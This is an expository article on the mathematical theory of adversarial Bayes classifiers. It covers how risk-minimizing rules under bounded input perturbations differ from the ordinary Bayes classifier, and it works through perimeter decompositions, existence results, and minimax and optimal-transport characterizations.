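# How optimal adversarial classifiers differ from the Bayes classifier near the decision boundary

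## The ordinary Bayes rule and the adversarial loss

Binary classification assigns one of two labels, 0 or 1, to an input such as an image or a blood test. A classifier is a fixed rule for assigning these labels. If the statistics of the data are known, the best possible rule is the Bayes classifier, which chooses the more likely class at each input. In adversarial classification, an attacker may shift each input a small distance before the classifier receives it. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a rule that makes the fewest errors under such an attack. Its boundary between the classes can differ from the Bayes classifier's, and in some problems it gives a single label to a region where the Bayes classifier uses both.

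Interest in classification under attack grew out of image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's classification. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly notice, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Distortions averaging 0.058, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image in its training set. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, so the problem lies in the worst nearby inputs rather than typical ones.

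Training on attacked images makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust network classifies 93.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly. On ImageNet, a larger collection, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust classifiers with accuracies of 71.0% to 79.7% on unaltered images, and 42.2% to 62.3% under shifts half as large as those on CIFAR-10.

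Such figures do not separate the faults of a trained network from losses that no classifier could avoid on the same data. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, studied the optimum instead. They asked how much an attacker raises the lowest achievable error. They also asked, "How does the optimal adversarial classifier differ from the standard optimal classifier?" They described the second question as open and answered it for a few families of distributions on the real line. The problem is still active. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the distance between the two classifiers when the attacker's reach is small.

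### Choosing the likelier class

A classifier is the same thing as a set. Write A for the set of inputs that get label 1, and A^c for its complement, the inputs that get label 0. Write P0(S) for the probability that a data point belongs to class 0 and lies in the set S, and P1(S) for the same with class 1. Their densities are p0 and p1. These already include the class weights, so p0 integrates to the overall share of class 0 and p1 to the share of class 1. The sum ρ = p0 + p1 is the density of the data as a whole, and

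η(x) = p1(x) / ρ(x)

is the probability that a data point found at x belongs to class 1.

The class weights can change which guess is better. Suppose that 10% of patients have an illness, and that a blood reading is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. Up to a common factor, p1 is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 at that reading and p0 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Then η = 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, so "healthy" is the better guess even though the reading is more typical of the ill.

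The ordinary risk of A is the probability of an error when nobody interferes. An error is a class 0 point inside A or a class 1 point outside it, so

R(A) = P0(A) + P1(A^c) = ∫_A p0 dx + ∫_{A^c} p1 dx.

Assigning label 1 at x adds p0(x) to the risk integral, and assigning label 0 adds p1(x). The choice at x doesn't affect what any other point adds, so choosing the label that adds less at each point minimises the risk. This gives label 1 where p1 > p0, or equivalently η > 1/2, and label 0 where η < 1/2. The minimum risk is the integral of min(p0, p1).

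What about η = 1/2? Rewriting the risk makes the answer plain. Since P1(A^c) is the total share of class 1 minus P1(A),

R(A) = (share of class 1) − ∫_A (p1 − p0) dx.

On the tie set, the points where η = 1/2, the difference p1 − p0 is zero, so adding any part of the tie set to A or removing it does not change R(A). Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, therefore counts the Bayes classifier as unique when the tie set has probability zero. Labels in regions without data (ρ = 0) also do not affect R(A), because they contribute nothing to either integral.

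In the extreme case where p0 = p1 = 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, every classifier has ordinary risk 1/2, including one that switches label every thousandth of a unit. An attacker who can move inputs by a thousandth can make the switching classifier misclassify every data point, but can't raise the risk of a classifier that always outputs 1. This supports a point in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022), which suggests that the freedom to choose among classifiers with equal ordinary risk may make classifiers fragile.

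### The loss under attack

The attacker knows the rule A and the true class of each data point, and may move the point by a distance of at most ε, the perturbation radius. Distance is measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary straight-line distance, while the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change to any single coordinate, which for an image is the largest change to any pixel value. The adversarial 0-1 loss at a data point (x, y), with input x and true label y, is 1 if A assigns a label other than y to some x′ within ε of x, and 0 otherwise. A point that A already misclassifies still has loss 1, since the attacker can leave it where it is. Adversarial risk is therefore never lower than ordinary risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

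To write the risk as a formula, take a class 0 point at x. It becomes an error if the attacker can push it into A, in other words if some point of A lies within ε of x. The set of all such x is the ε-expansion of A, written A^ε. On the line, for instance, the interval from 0 to 1 expands to the interval from −ε to 1 + ε. A class 1 point becomes an error if some point of A^c lies within ε of it, which puts it in (A^c)^ε. Adding up,

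R^ε(A) = P0(A^ε) + P1((A^c)^ε).

An adversarial Bayes classifier is any set A that minimizes this sum, and at least one such set always exists. Some papers define p0 and p1 without the class weights and multiply the two terms by those weights instead, which gives the same sum.

Adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition, as Pydi and Jog (2022) observe in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. The formula above compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the label the data point had before it was moved. Gourdeau and colleagues, who studied the case where every input has one true label, called this the constant-in-the-ball risk. The most relevant alternative here is their exact-in-the-ball risk, which compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the true label at x′. Under this definition, the true labelling has risk zero for every ε, as Pydi and Jog noted in 2019. When every input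 has one true label, the true labelling is also the Bayes classifier, so the same rule is optimal with and without an attacker.

Keeping the original label assumes that a small shift does not change an object's class. That is hard to dispute for imperceptible changes to a photograph. It becomes less natural as ε grows, because the attacker can then move a point of one class to a spot where only the other class occurs, and the loss still treats the old label as correct there. Pydi and Jog point out that, under this definition, even the Bayes classifier can have positive adversarial risk, and no classifier can reach zero unless the regions where the two classes occur are at least 2ε apart.

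The expansion of a Borel set may not be Borel, and its probability is then undefined. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, address this by using a larger family of measurable sets. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray instead let the attacker move a point by strictly less than ε. For data with densities, the two conventions give every measurable set the same risk, because the points at a distance of exactly ε from a set have zero volume. For data concentrated at single points, the risks can differ. In what follows, the attacker may move a point by the full ε.

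### Why the point-by-point argument fails

The derivation of the Bayes rule used the fact that the label a classifier assigns at x affects the loss only at x. This no longer holds under attack. Awasthi and colleagues stress that the adversarial loss at x depends on the labels throughout the ball of radius ε around x. The label at any one point therefore affects the loss at every data point within ε of it.

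Changing a classifier's prediction at a single point can raise its adversarial risk without changing its ordinary risk. Suppose all the data belong to class 1 and are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the attacker can move each point by up to ε = 0.1. The classifier that always predicts 1 makes no errors, with or without an attacker. If we change its prediction to 0 at x = 0.5 alone, its ordinary risk stays at zero, because a data point falls on exactly 0.5 with probability zero. But the attacker can now move every point between 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, so the adversarial risk rises to 0.2.

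The adversarial loss at x is p0(x) if the whole ball around x has label 1, and p1(x) if the whole ball has label 0. If the ball contains both labels, the attacker can cause an error on either class, and the loss is p0(x) + p1(x). The loss at any single x is therefore smallest when the entire ball has the label of the class that is likelier at x. But the balls around neighbouring points overlap, so where the likelier class changes from one point to the next, no labelling can achieve this for every point. Some points must have a higher loss, and one cannot tell which without considering the labels over a whole region at once.

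### Two points too close together

The smallest example of such a conflict has two possible inputs on a line. Class 1 has mass 0.6, all at 0, and class 0 has mass 0.4, all at 1.5ε. These are point masses rather than densities, but both risk formulas apply unchanged.

Without an attacker, any rule that assigns label 1 to the point 0 and label 0 to the point 1.5ε makes no errors, so the Bayes error is 0. The natural choice is a cut at the midpoint, 0.75ε, which is as far as possible from both points.

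Under attack, a cut at the midpoint gives the highest possible risk. Let A, the set labeled 1, be everything up to and including 0.75ε. Then A^ε reaches 1.75ε and contains the class 0 point. The complement of A starts just above 0.75ε, so its expansion starts just above −0.25ε and contains the class 1 point. The attacker can therefore cause an error at every data point, and the adversarial risk is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The same calculation for a cut at any position t, with label 1 up to and including t and label 0 beyond it, gives the following.

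| Position of the cut | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk | Class that fails under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | class 1 |
| 0 ≤ t < 0.5ε | 0 | 0.6 | class 1 |
| 0.5ε ≤ t < ε | 0 | 1 | both |
| ε ≤ t < 1.5ε | 0 | 0.4 | class 0 |
| t ≥ 1.5ε | 0.4 | 0.4 | class 0 |

No set, even one with several pieces, has an adversarial loss below 0.4. The attacker can move the class 1 point anywhere from −ε to ε and the class 0 point anywhere from 0.5ε to 2.5ε, so both can reach 0.75ε. If a rule gives that spot label 1, the attacker can make it misclassify the class 0 point, which adds 0.4 to the loss. If the rule gives it label 0, the attacker can do the same with the class 1 point, which adds 0.6. Labeling the whole line 1 attains the minimum of 0.4 by always classifying the heavier class correctly and the lighter one incorrectly. A^ε is then the whole line, which contributes P0 = 0.4,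 and the complement is empty, so it contributes nothing.

With the two points a fixed distance g apart, the optimal adversarial risk is 0 while ε is below g/2, because the two balls are disjoint and a cut at the midpoint classifies both correctly. At ε = g/2 the balls touch, and the optimal risk jumps to 0.4.

The table also shows that "label everything 1" and the cut at ε are both adversarial Bayes classifiers, with an adversarial risk of 0.4. The cut at ε makes no ordinary errors, so it is also a Bayes classifier, whereas the constant rule gets the class 0 point wrong even without an attack. Minimizing adversarial risk therefore doesn't require this error here. Frank found richer examples on the line in which rules with the same minimal adversarial risk had different ordinary risks, and suggested that choosing carefully among them could reduce the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

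## The extra cost of points near the boundary

Attacking a point that the classifier already gets wrong adds no error. The extra errors come only from correctly classified points close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. Adversarial risk is therefore the ordinary risk plus the probability of drawing such a point.

### Splitting the adversarial risk

Every point of A lies in the expansion A^ε, because the attacker may leave a point where it is. So A^ε consists of A itself and a layer around it, and P0(A^ε) is P0(A) plus the class 0 mass in that layer. Likewise, the expansion of A^c consists of A^c and the points of A that lie within ε of it. Adding the two expansions gives

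R^ε(A) = R(A) + P0(points outside A, within ε of A) + P1(points inside A, within ε of A^c).

Bungert and colleagues proved that this identity holds exactly for every ε, any data distribution and any notion of distance. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that the 2019 paper introducing TRADES, a method for training robust networks, had already given an exact decomposition of this kind.

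Both added terms count only correctly classified points, which are class 0 points outside A and class 1 points inside A. R(A) already includes the misclassified points in the boundary strip, so attacking them adds no further error.

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean −1 for class 0 and 1 for class 1. The rule assigns label 1 to every point above 0, and an attack can move a point by up to ε = 0.5. Without an attack, a class 0 point is misclassified if it lies above 0, one standard deviation from its mean, which has probability 0.159. With an attack, it is misclassified if it lies above −0.5, which has probability 0.309. Class 1 has the same two probabilities by symmetry, so the attack adds 0.150 to the overall probability of error.

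| Position of the data point | Share of the data | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side, more than 0.5 from the cut | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct side, within 0.5 of the cut | 0.150 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong side, within 0.5 of the cut | 0.092 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong side, more than 0.5 from the cut | 0.067 | 1 | 1 |

The strip holds 0.242 of the data but adds only 0.150 to the risk. A rule that labels every point 1 has no boundary and no added risk, but its ordinary risk is 0.5, so a rule with a boundary does better here.

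### Why the added term is a perimeter

Bungert and colleagues divide the two added terms by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter, so that adversarial risk equals ordinary risk plus ε times this perimeter. The name makes sense if we compute it for a disc in the plane. Let A be a disc of radius s, larger than ε, and let p0 and p1 be constant near its edge. The ring just outside the disc has area π(2sε + ε²), and the ring just inside has area π(2sε − ε²). Weighting the outer ring by p0 and the inner ring by p1, then dividing by ε, gives

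2πs(p0 + p1) + πε(p0 − p1).

The first term is the circumference times the density of the data. The second term arises because the outer ring is slightly larger than the inner one, and it disappears as ε shrinks to zero. The value is called "nonlocal" because it depends on data throughout the rings, up to a distance ε from the boundary, and not just on the boundary itself.

Unlike ordinary length, this perimeter depends on the data and can change when the two labels are swapped. A boundary with no data within ε of it has zero perimeter, however long it is. If the disc gets label 0 and its surroundings get label 1, the second term above changes sign.

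Image processing has long used problems of the same form, which look for a shape that is close to a given one but has a short outline. The match is closest when the classes do not overlap, so that some region Ω contains all the class 1 data and no class 0 data. The ordinary risk of A is then the mass of the data that lies in exactly one of A and Ω, and minimising adversarial risk means keeping A close to Ω while avoiding boundary in places with a lot of data. However, ε sets both the weight of the perimeter and the width of the strip, so a stronger attack also changes what the perimeter measures.

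Random noise produces no such term. Bungert and colleagues show that shifting every input by a random amount drawn from the same distribution blurs each class density. The best rule then assigns each point separately to the class that is more likely under the blurred densities.

### What a single point can cost

The split shows how much a single misplaced label, like the one in the earlier example, raises the adversarial risk in general. If a point inside A that is more than 2ε from A^c is given label 0, the attacker can move every class 1 point in the surrounding ball to it. None of those points was vulnerable before, so the adversarial risk rises by the class 1 mass of the whole ball.

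In the normal example, relabelling only the point 1.5 makes the class 1 data between 1 and 2 vulnerable to attack. These make up 0.171 of all the data, so the adversarial risk rises from 0.309 to 0.479, while the ordinary risk stays at 0.159. Relabelling every whole number except 0 raises the adversarial risk to 1, because every ball of radius 0.5 then contains both labels, again without changing the ordinary risk.

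Expanding A and then shrinking the result removes many such defects. The set A^−ε consists of the points that the attacker cannot push out of A. The repaired set is E = (A^ε)^−ε, which contains A and every part of A^c too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. When only the point 1.5 has been relabelled, this repair restores the original cut.

The repair never raises the adversarial risk. E has the same expansion as A, so the class 0 term is unchanged. The complement of E lies inside the complement of A, so the class 1 term cannot grow. Shrinking A first and then expanding it instead removes the parts of A that are too thin to hold a ball, and this cannot raise the risk either.

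Awasthi and colleagues use these operations to show that, under some optimal rule, every point labelled 1 lies in a ball of radius ε whose points are all labelled 1. Another optimal rule has the same property for label 0. They call this property pseudo-certifiable robustness. It is weaker than robustness at every point, which is impossible near a boundary because it requires the ball centred on each point to have a single label.

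The repair does not always produce an optimal rule. If we start from the rule with all the relabelled whole numbers, expanding and shrinking labels the entire line 1. This lowers the risk from 1 to 0.5, but the plain cut at 0 has a risk of only 0.309.

### Combining two optimal rules

An adversarial problem can have many optimal rules, and Bungert and colleagues found that they fit together in an orderly way. For any two sets A and B,

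R^ε(A ∪ B) + R^ε(A ∩ B) ≤ R^ε(A) + R^ε(B).

This property is called submodularity. For ordinary risk the two sides are equal, because each point contributes the same total to both. Under attack, the left side can be smaller because of how sets expand. The expansion of A ∪ B is the union of A^ε and B^ε. The expansion of A ∩ B lies inside the intersection of A^ε and B^ε but can be smaller, because a point may be close to A and close to B without being close to any point they share. The class 0 mass on the left is therefore at most the class 0 mass on the right. The same argument applied to the complements covers class 1.

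Suppose A and B are both optimal, with risk m. The right side is 2m, and neither term on the left can be below m, so both equal m. The union and the intersection of two optimal rules are therefore optimal.

Bungert and colleagues obtain a largest optimal rule by taking unions of more and more optimal rules, and a smallest one by taking intersections. Apart from sets of measure zero, each is unique and every other optimal rule lies between them. The optimal attack, described in the next section, yields both as threshold rules.

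The converse is false. In the earlier example with p0 = p1, the empty set and the whole line are both optimal. The rule that switches label every thousandth of a unit lies between them but is not optimal.

### Replacing sets by soft labels

Minimising over sets is awkward because the average of two sets is not a set. Bungert and colleagues therefore allow soft labels, functions u with values between 0 and 1, and extend the adversarial risk to

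J(u) = ∫ (highest value of u within ε of x) p0(x) dx + ∫ (1 − lowest value of u within ε of x) p1(x) dx.

If u takes only the values 0 and 1, J(u) is the adversarial risk of the set where u = 1. J is also convex, meaning that its value at the average of two soft labellings is at most the average of its values at the two labellings. This follows because the highest value of an average is at most the average of the highest values, and the lowest value of an average is at least the average of the lowest values.

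Enlarging a minimisation problem like this usually risks lowering the minimum. Here it can't. Choose a cutoff t between 0 and 1 and give label 1 to the points where u is at least t. Each cutoff gives an ordinary set, and J(u) equals the average adversarial risk of these sets over all t:

J(u) = ∫_0^1 R^ε({u ≥ t}) dt.

For example, if u is 1/2 everywhere, cutoffs up to 1/2 label everything 1 and higher cutoffs label everything 0. The first rule misclassifies all of class 0 and the second misclassifies all of class 1, so the average error over the cutoffs is 1/2, which equals J(u).

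An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so soft labels do no better than sets. If u is optimal, almost every cutoff must give an optimal set. The relaxed problem therefore has the same minimum as the original, but this depends on the 0-1 loss. Bungert and colleagues note that the corresponding problem for cross-entropy, a loss common in training neural networks, need not have the same solutions when functions replace sets.

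### When an optimal rule exists

The risk has an infimum, but there may be no rule that attains it. There is always a sequence of rules whose risks approach the infimum, but the rules themselves might not converge. For example, if each rule has finer stripes than the one before, the sequence averages out to a uniform soft label of 1/2 and has no set as its limit.

For open balls, where the attacker can move a point only by strictly less than ε, Bungert and colleagues solve this problem with soft labels. A subsequence of the rules converges, in an averaged sense, to a soft labelling u. They show that J(u) is no higher than the limit of the risks, so u is optimal. For almost every threshold, the set of points where u exceeds the threshold is then optimal too.

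Convergence in an averaged sense does not determine the labels on sets of measure zero, and those labels can still ruin a rule, as the relabelled whole numbers did. The proof therefore assigns label 1 to the entire ball around a data point if almost all of that ball has label 1, and it treats label 0 in the same way. Two open balls with different labels cannot overlap, because they would then share a small ball, almost all of which would need to have both labels. This argument fails for closed balls, which can touch at a single point that has no volume.

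The measure that defines "almost all" must also cover places without data. Suppose all the class 0 data are at −1 and all the class 1 data are at 1, with equal weights, and ε is between 1 and 2. As with the two nearby points earlier, no rule can protect both groups, so the risk is at least 1/2. If we ignored labels at places without data, a cut at 0 would appear to have risk 0. Bungert and colleagues avoid this by adding a measure that is positive everywhere, such as a normal distribution, to the data distribution.

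Closed balls, where the attacker may use the full distance ε, need a different proof. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, NeurIPS 2021) gave one for any data distribution, but only for certain norms. Ryan Murray, one of Bungert's co-authors, found an error that stemmed from the paper's definition of pseudo-certifiable robustness. The corrected theorem covers every norm but assumes that at least one class has a density, and it no longer includes the claim that a single optimal rule is pseudo-certifiably robust for both labels.

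The corrected proof again starts with rules A_n whose risks approach the minimum. It works with the expansions A_n^ε, which are unions of balls and so have boundaries of zero volume. One can therefore choose a subsequence whose expansions converge except on a set of zero volume. The limiting rule gives label 1 to every point that infinitely many of the chosen A_n contain, and its risk is no higher than the limit of the risks. The proof uses the density assumption at the convergence step, because a class with a density puts no mass on a set of zero volume.

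A finite data set has no density in either class, so the corrected theorem doesn't apply to it. An optimal rule still exists, because the risk depends only on which data points fail, and there are only finitely many sets of points that could fail.

Open balls also avoid the measurability problem described earlier, since a union of open balls is an open set and so has a well-defined probability. For closed balls, Awasthi and colleagues use the larger family of universally measurable sets, which are those measurable under the completion of every finite Borel measure. Expanding a universally measurable set gives another universally measurable set. Frank notes that minimising over this larger family guarantees optimal rules with better regularity.

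The choice between open and closed balls can change the optimal risk when the data consist of isolated points. Bungert and colleagues consider four equally weighted points at the corners of a square with side 2ε, with class 1 at two opposite corners and class 0 at the other two. The open balls around the corners do not overlap, so many rules have adversarial risk 0. Among these rules, the smallest class 1 region consists of the two class 1 balls, and the largest is everything outside the two class 0 balls.

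With closed balls, the optimal risk for these four points is 1/2. Each corner's ball now touches the balls of its two neighbours, both of the opposite class, at the midpoints of the sides, so at least one corner on every side must fail. Opposite sides of the square share no corners, so at least two of the four corners must fail. Labelling everything 1 achieves this bound.

### A bound using the whole strip

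The exact split counts only correctly classified points, so computing it requires both class densities near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the boundary susceptibility probability. It is the probability that the ball around a data point contains both labels, and it depends only on the rule and on the overall distribution of inputs. Call it B^ε(A). Write R* for the ordinary Bayes risk, and let E(A) = R(A) − R* and E^ε(A) = R^ε(A) − R* be the excess risks without and with an attack. Then

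½ [E(A) + B^ε(A)] ≤ E^ε(A) ≤ E(A) + B^ε(A).

The proof compares the excess losses at each point x. Let Δ be the distance of η(x) from 1/2. If the ball around x has a single label, the excess is 0 when the rule agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2Δ when it does not, with or without an attack. If the ball contains both labels, the adversarial loss is 1 and the smallest ordinary loss is 1/2 − Δ, so the excess is 1/2 + Δ. This is at most 1, and it is half of 1 + 2Δ, the largest amount a point can add to E(A) + B^ε(A). Averaging over the data gives both inequalities.

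Zhang and colleagues state the result for data in a unit cube, but this argument also works on the whole line. In the normal example, the cut at 0 is the Bayes classifier, so E(A) = 0. The strip has mass 0.242, so the adversarial excess must be between 0.121 and 0.242, and its exact value is 0.150. The lower bound is exact for a Bayes classifier when η = 1/2 throughout the strip, and the upper bound is exact when the class of every point there is certain and the rule classifies it correctly.

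The bound also helps to show how much any rule must lose. Suppose η crosses 1/2 on a stretch of width h and differs from 1/2 by about h^β there, where β measures the smoothness of η. A rule that gives the whole stretch a single label adds ordinary risk of order h^β × h = h^(β+1). A rule that keeps both labels has a boundary strip with mass of order ε. Removing the boundary therefore adds less risk than keeping it, up to constant factors, when h is below ε^(1/(β+1)).

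Zhang and colleagues construct distributions with many such crossings to find the worst case. They assume that the probability of η lying within t of 1/2 is at most of order t^α, along with conditions on the smoothness of η, measured by β, and the density of the data. If αβ < 1, the lowest adversarial risk can exceed the Bayes risk by order ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), even when the distribution is fully known. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, this excess risk is of order ε^(3/4), so making ε a hundred times smaller reduces it by a factor of only about 32 in the worst case. If αβ > 1, the worst-case excess risk is proportional to ε. In several dimensions, β is the smoothness of η in its roughest coordinate direction, and extra smoothness in the other directions does not change the order of the excess risk.

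## The strongest attack and the threshold rule it implies

The definition of adversarial risk lets the attacker see the classifier before moving the data. If the attacker had to move the data first, the best classifier would be the Bayes classifier for the moved data. The attacker would then choose the movement that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart. Moving first does not weaken the attacker, so the least adversarial risk equals the Bayes risk on the hardest data the attacker can create. The search for an optimal rule therefore reduces to comparing the two classes' densities in those data.

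### What an attacker can do to a distribution

Moving data points turns the class distributions P0 and P1 into new distributions P0′ and P1′. The attacker can reach P0′ from P0 if no part of the mass has to travel further than ε. To write this in symbols, take a coupling of two distributions Q and Q′, which is a distribution γ over pairs (x, x′) such that x alone has distribution Q and x′ alone has distribution Q′. Each pair records where a piece of mass starts and where it ends. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is

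W∞(Q, Q′) = inf_γ ess sup ‖x − x′‖.

The "ess sup" is the longest distance that any mass travels under γ, ignoring pairs of total probability zero, and the infimum is the smallest such distance over all couplings. The Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε around Q contains every Q′ with W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε.

The more common Wasserstein-1 distance averages the movement instead. If Q has all its mass at 0 and Q′ has 99% at 0 and 1% at 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01, but W∞ is 1. W∞ fits the adversarial problem because the limit ε applies to every data point separately.

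For a fixed rule A, the most class 0 mass that the attacker can bring into A is the mass that starts within ε of it. Pydi and Jog proved this in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, taking care of the measurability problems:

max P0′(A) = P0(A^ε), over all P0′ with W∞(P0, P0′) ≤ ε.

The same holds for class 1 and A^c, so the adversarial risk of A is the largest ordinary risk A can have on attacked data.

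### Why moving first costs the attacker nothing

Half of the claim needs no theorem. Take any rule A and any attack within the limit. The adversarial risk of A is at least its ordinary risk on the attacked data, because the attacker could choose this attack. That ordinary risk is at least the Bayes risk of the attacked data. So

R^ε(A) ≥ P0′(A) + P1′(A^c) ≥ ∫ min(p0′, p1′) dx,

where p0′ and p1′ are the attacked densities, and a sum replaces the integral for point masses. Every attack thus gives a lower bound that holds for all classifiers at once.

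The minimax theorem adds that the best of these bounds is exact:

min_A R^ε(A) = max ∫ min(p0′, p1′) dx, over all attacks with W∞(P0, P0′) ≤ ε and W∞(P1, P1′) ≤ ε.

Pydi and Jog proved it for arbitrary distributions in d-dimensional space and showed that there exist a rule and an attack that attain the two sides. Their proof uses the submodularity of P0(A^ε), the same property that makes unions and intersections of optimal rules optimal. Submodularity lets them apply a theory that Huber and Strassen developed in 1973 for statistical tests with uncertain distributions. Frank also credits the theorem to work by Frank and Niles-Weed.

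The optimal rule and the optimal attack form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Choosing the rule at random doesn't help either, because every rule's risk against the optimal attack is at least the Bayes risk of the attacked data, and so the average risk is too.

In the earlier two-point example, class 1 has mass 0.6 and class 0 has mass 0.4. Moving both points to 0.75ε gives a Bayes risk of 0.4, the minimum found in that example.

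An attacker who moves first may have to split the mass at a point. Suppose class 1 has mass 0.5 at 0, and class 0 has mass 0.25 at each of −1.5ε and 1.5ε. If the attacker moves all the class 1 mass to 0.75ε, it can overlap only the right-hand half of class 0, and the Bayes risk is 0.25. If the attacker moves half of it to −0.75ε and half to 0.75ε, it can overlap both halves, and the Bayes risk rises to 0.5. An attacker who already knows the rule needs only one good destination per data point. The definition of W∞ uses couplings, which permit splitting, and the minimax theorem would fail here if each point could have only one destination.

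### Pairing points of opposite classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived the optimal value differently in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. As in the two-point example, an adversary can move two points of opposite classes to their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart, so every classifier misclassifies at least one of them. Finding many such pairs, with no point used twice, gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier.

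For equal class weights, let q0 and q1 be the class distributions rescaled to have total mass 1. Pair the two classes through a coupling π, and choose it so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart:

D_ε(q0, q1) = min_π π(‖x0 − x1‖ > 2ε).

The least adversarial risk is

min_A R^ε(A) = ½ [1 − D_ε(q0, q1)].

This is an optimal-transport problem whose cost function is 0 for a close pair and 1 for a distant pair. At ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that q0 and q1 assign to the same set. The formula then gives the ordinary Bayes risk. Pydi and Jog published a shorter proof in the same year.

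The bound depends on how the points are paired. Let ε = 1, with class 0 at 0, 3 and 12, class 1 at 2, 4.5 and 9, and equal mass on all six points. Pairing 3 with 2, the nearest point of class 1, leaves no other pair within distance 2, so the bound is 1/6. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 4.5 gives two pairs within that distance and a bound of 1/3. A rule that assigns label 1 from 2 to 10.5 and label 0 elsewhere attains the bound of 1/3, because the attacker can cause errors only at the points 2 and 3.

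Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite data, the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about graphs. In the graph, a link joins every two points of opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart. The misclassified points must include at least one end of every link. Conversely, if a set of points touches every link, a rule can leave those points unprotected and protect all the others, because no two remaining balls of opposite classes overlap. The theorem equates the size of the smallest such set with the largest number of links that share no endpoint.

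For general distributions, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which gives

D_ε(q0, q1) = sup_B [q1(B) − q0(B^{2ε})].

Here B is the set of class 1 points that a rule protects, and B^{2ε} contains the class 0 points that the rule must expose to attack in return. Any set B gives a rule A = B^ε that protects at least the class 1 points in B and exposes only the class 0 points in B^{2ε}. Conversely, any rule A gives a set B = A^−ε, which contains the points that the attacker cannot push out of A, and the 2ε-expansion of this set lies inside A^ε. The formula's largest value over sets B therefore equals the largest value of q1(A^−ε) − q0(A^ε) over rules A, which is 1 minus twice the least adversarial risk.

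Turning pairs into attacks requires midpoints where paired points can meet. If all distinct points in a space are at distance 1 from each other and ε = 1/2, every two points are within 2ε of each other, but neither can move because every other point is more than ε away. Pydi and Jog's version for general metric spaces therefore assumes that every two points have a midpoint, which is always true when the distance comes from a norm. Under this assumption, they show that D_ε is the smallest total variation distance between an attacked version of q0 and an attacked version of q1. The pairing formula and the minimax formula therefore describe the same optimum.

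On the line, pairing class 0 points with class 1 points in order, from smallest to largest, works when the attacker can make the classes identical, but it can fail badly otherwise. The attacker can make them identical, so that D_ε = 0, exactly when matching quantiles of the two classes are never more than 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog give the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, means 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Pairing in order puts every pair at distance 1, which is too far for the attack, since it needs pairs within 2ε = 0.2. A better pairing shifts the class 0 density right by 0.2 and pairs the part that then overlaps the class 1 density. This part has mass 0.689, so the least adversarial risk is half of that, 0.345.

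When the two classes have the same mean but different spreads, shifting a whole class is no longer the best attack. Pydi and Jog instead divide the line into five parts. Near the centre, where the narrower class is denser, they pair points at the same location. In each tail, they pair points of the narrower class with points of the wider class 2ε further out. Between the centre and each tail, they match all the mass of both classes in pairs at most 2ε apart. A classifier can still tell apart only the unpaired mass, which belongs to the narrower class near the centre and to the wider class in the tails.

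### Unequal class weights

When one class has more mass than the other, some of its mass must remain unpaired. With the class weights included in P0 and P1, the least adversarial risk is the largest mass of class 1 that can be paired with an equal mass of class 0 at distances of at most 2ε. In the two-point example, only 0.4 of the class 1 mass can be paired, so the risk is 0.4.

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, extended the transport formula to unequal weights with a copy of the data in which every label is reversed. They transport the original data to the reversed copy at a cost of 1 wherever the labels disagree or the points are more than 2ε apart. A free transport from a class 1 point thus ends at a point that carries label 1 in the copy but came from class 0. If C is the lowest total cost,

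min_A R^ε(A) = ½ (1 − C).

Each close pair appears twice in this problem, once in each direction, so a paired mass of m gives C = 1 − 2m, and the formula returns m. In the two-point example, C is 0.2. García Trillos and Murray used the formula to check that decision boundaries found from local conditions were optimal among all classifiers.

Pydi and Jog reach the same value by selecting a part of the heavier class, equal in mass to the lighter class, and pairing only that part. If class 0 is T times as heavy as class 1, the result is

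min_A R^ε(A) = 1/(T + 1) × [1 − min_q D_ε(q, q1)],

where q ranges over probability distributions whose density is nowhere above T times that of q0. Choosing q amounts to deciding which class 0 points get a partner. Their proof generalises Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal mass.

### Matching a rule with an attack

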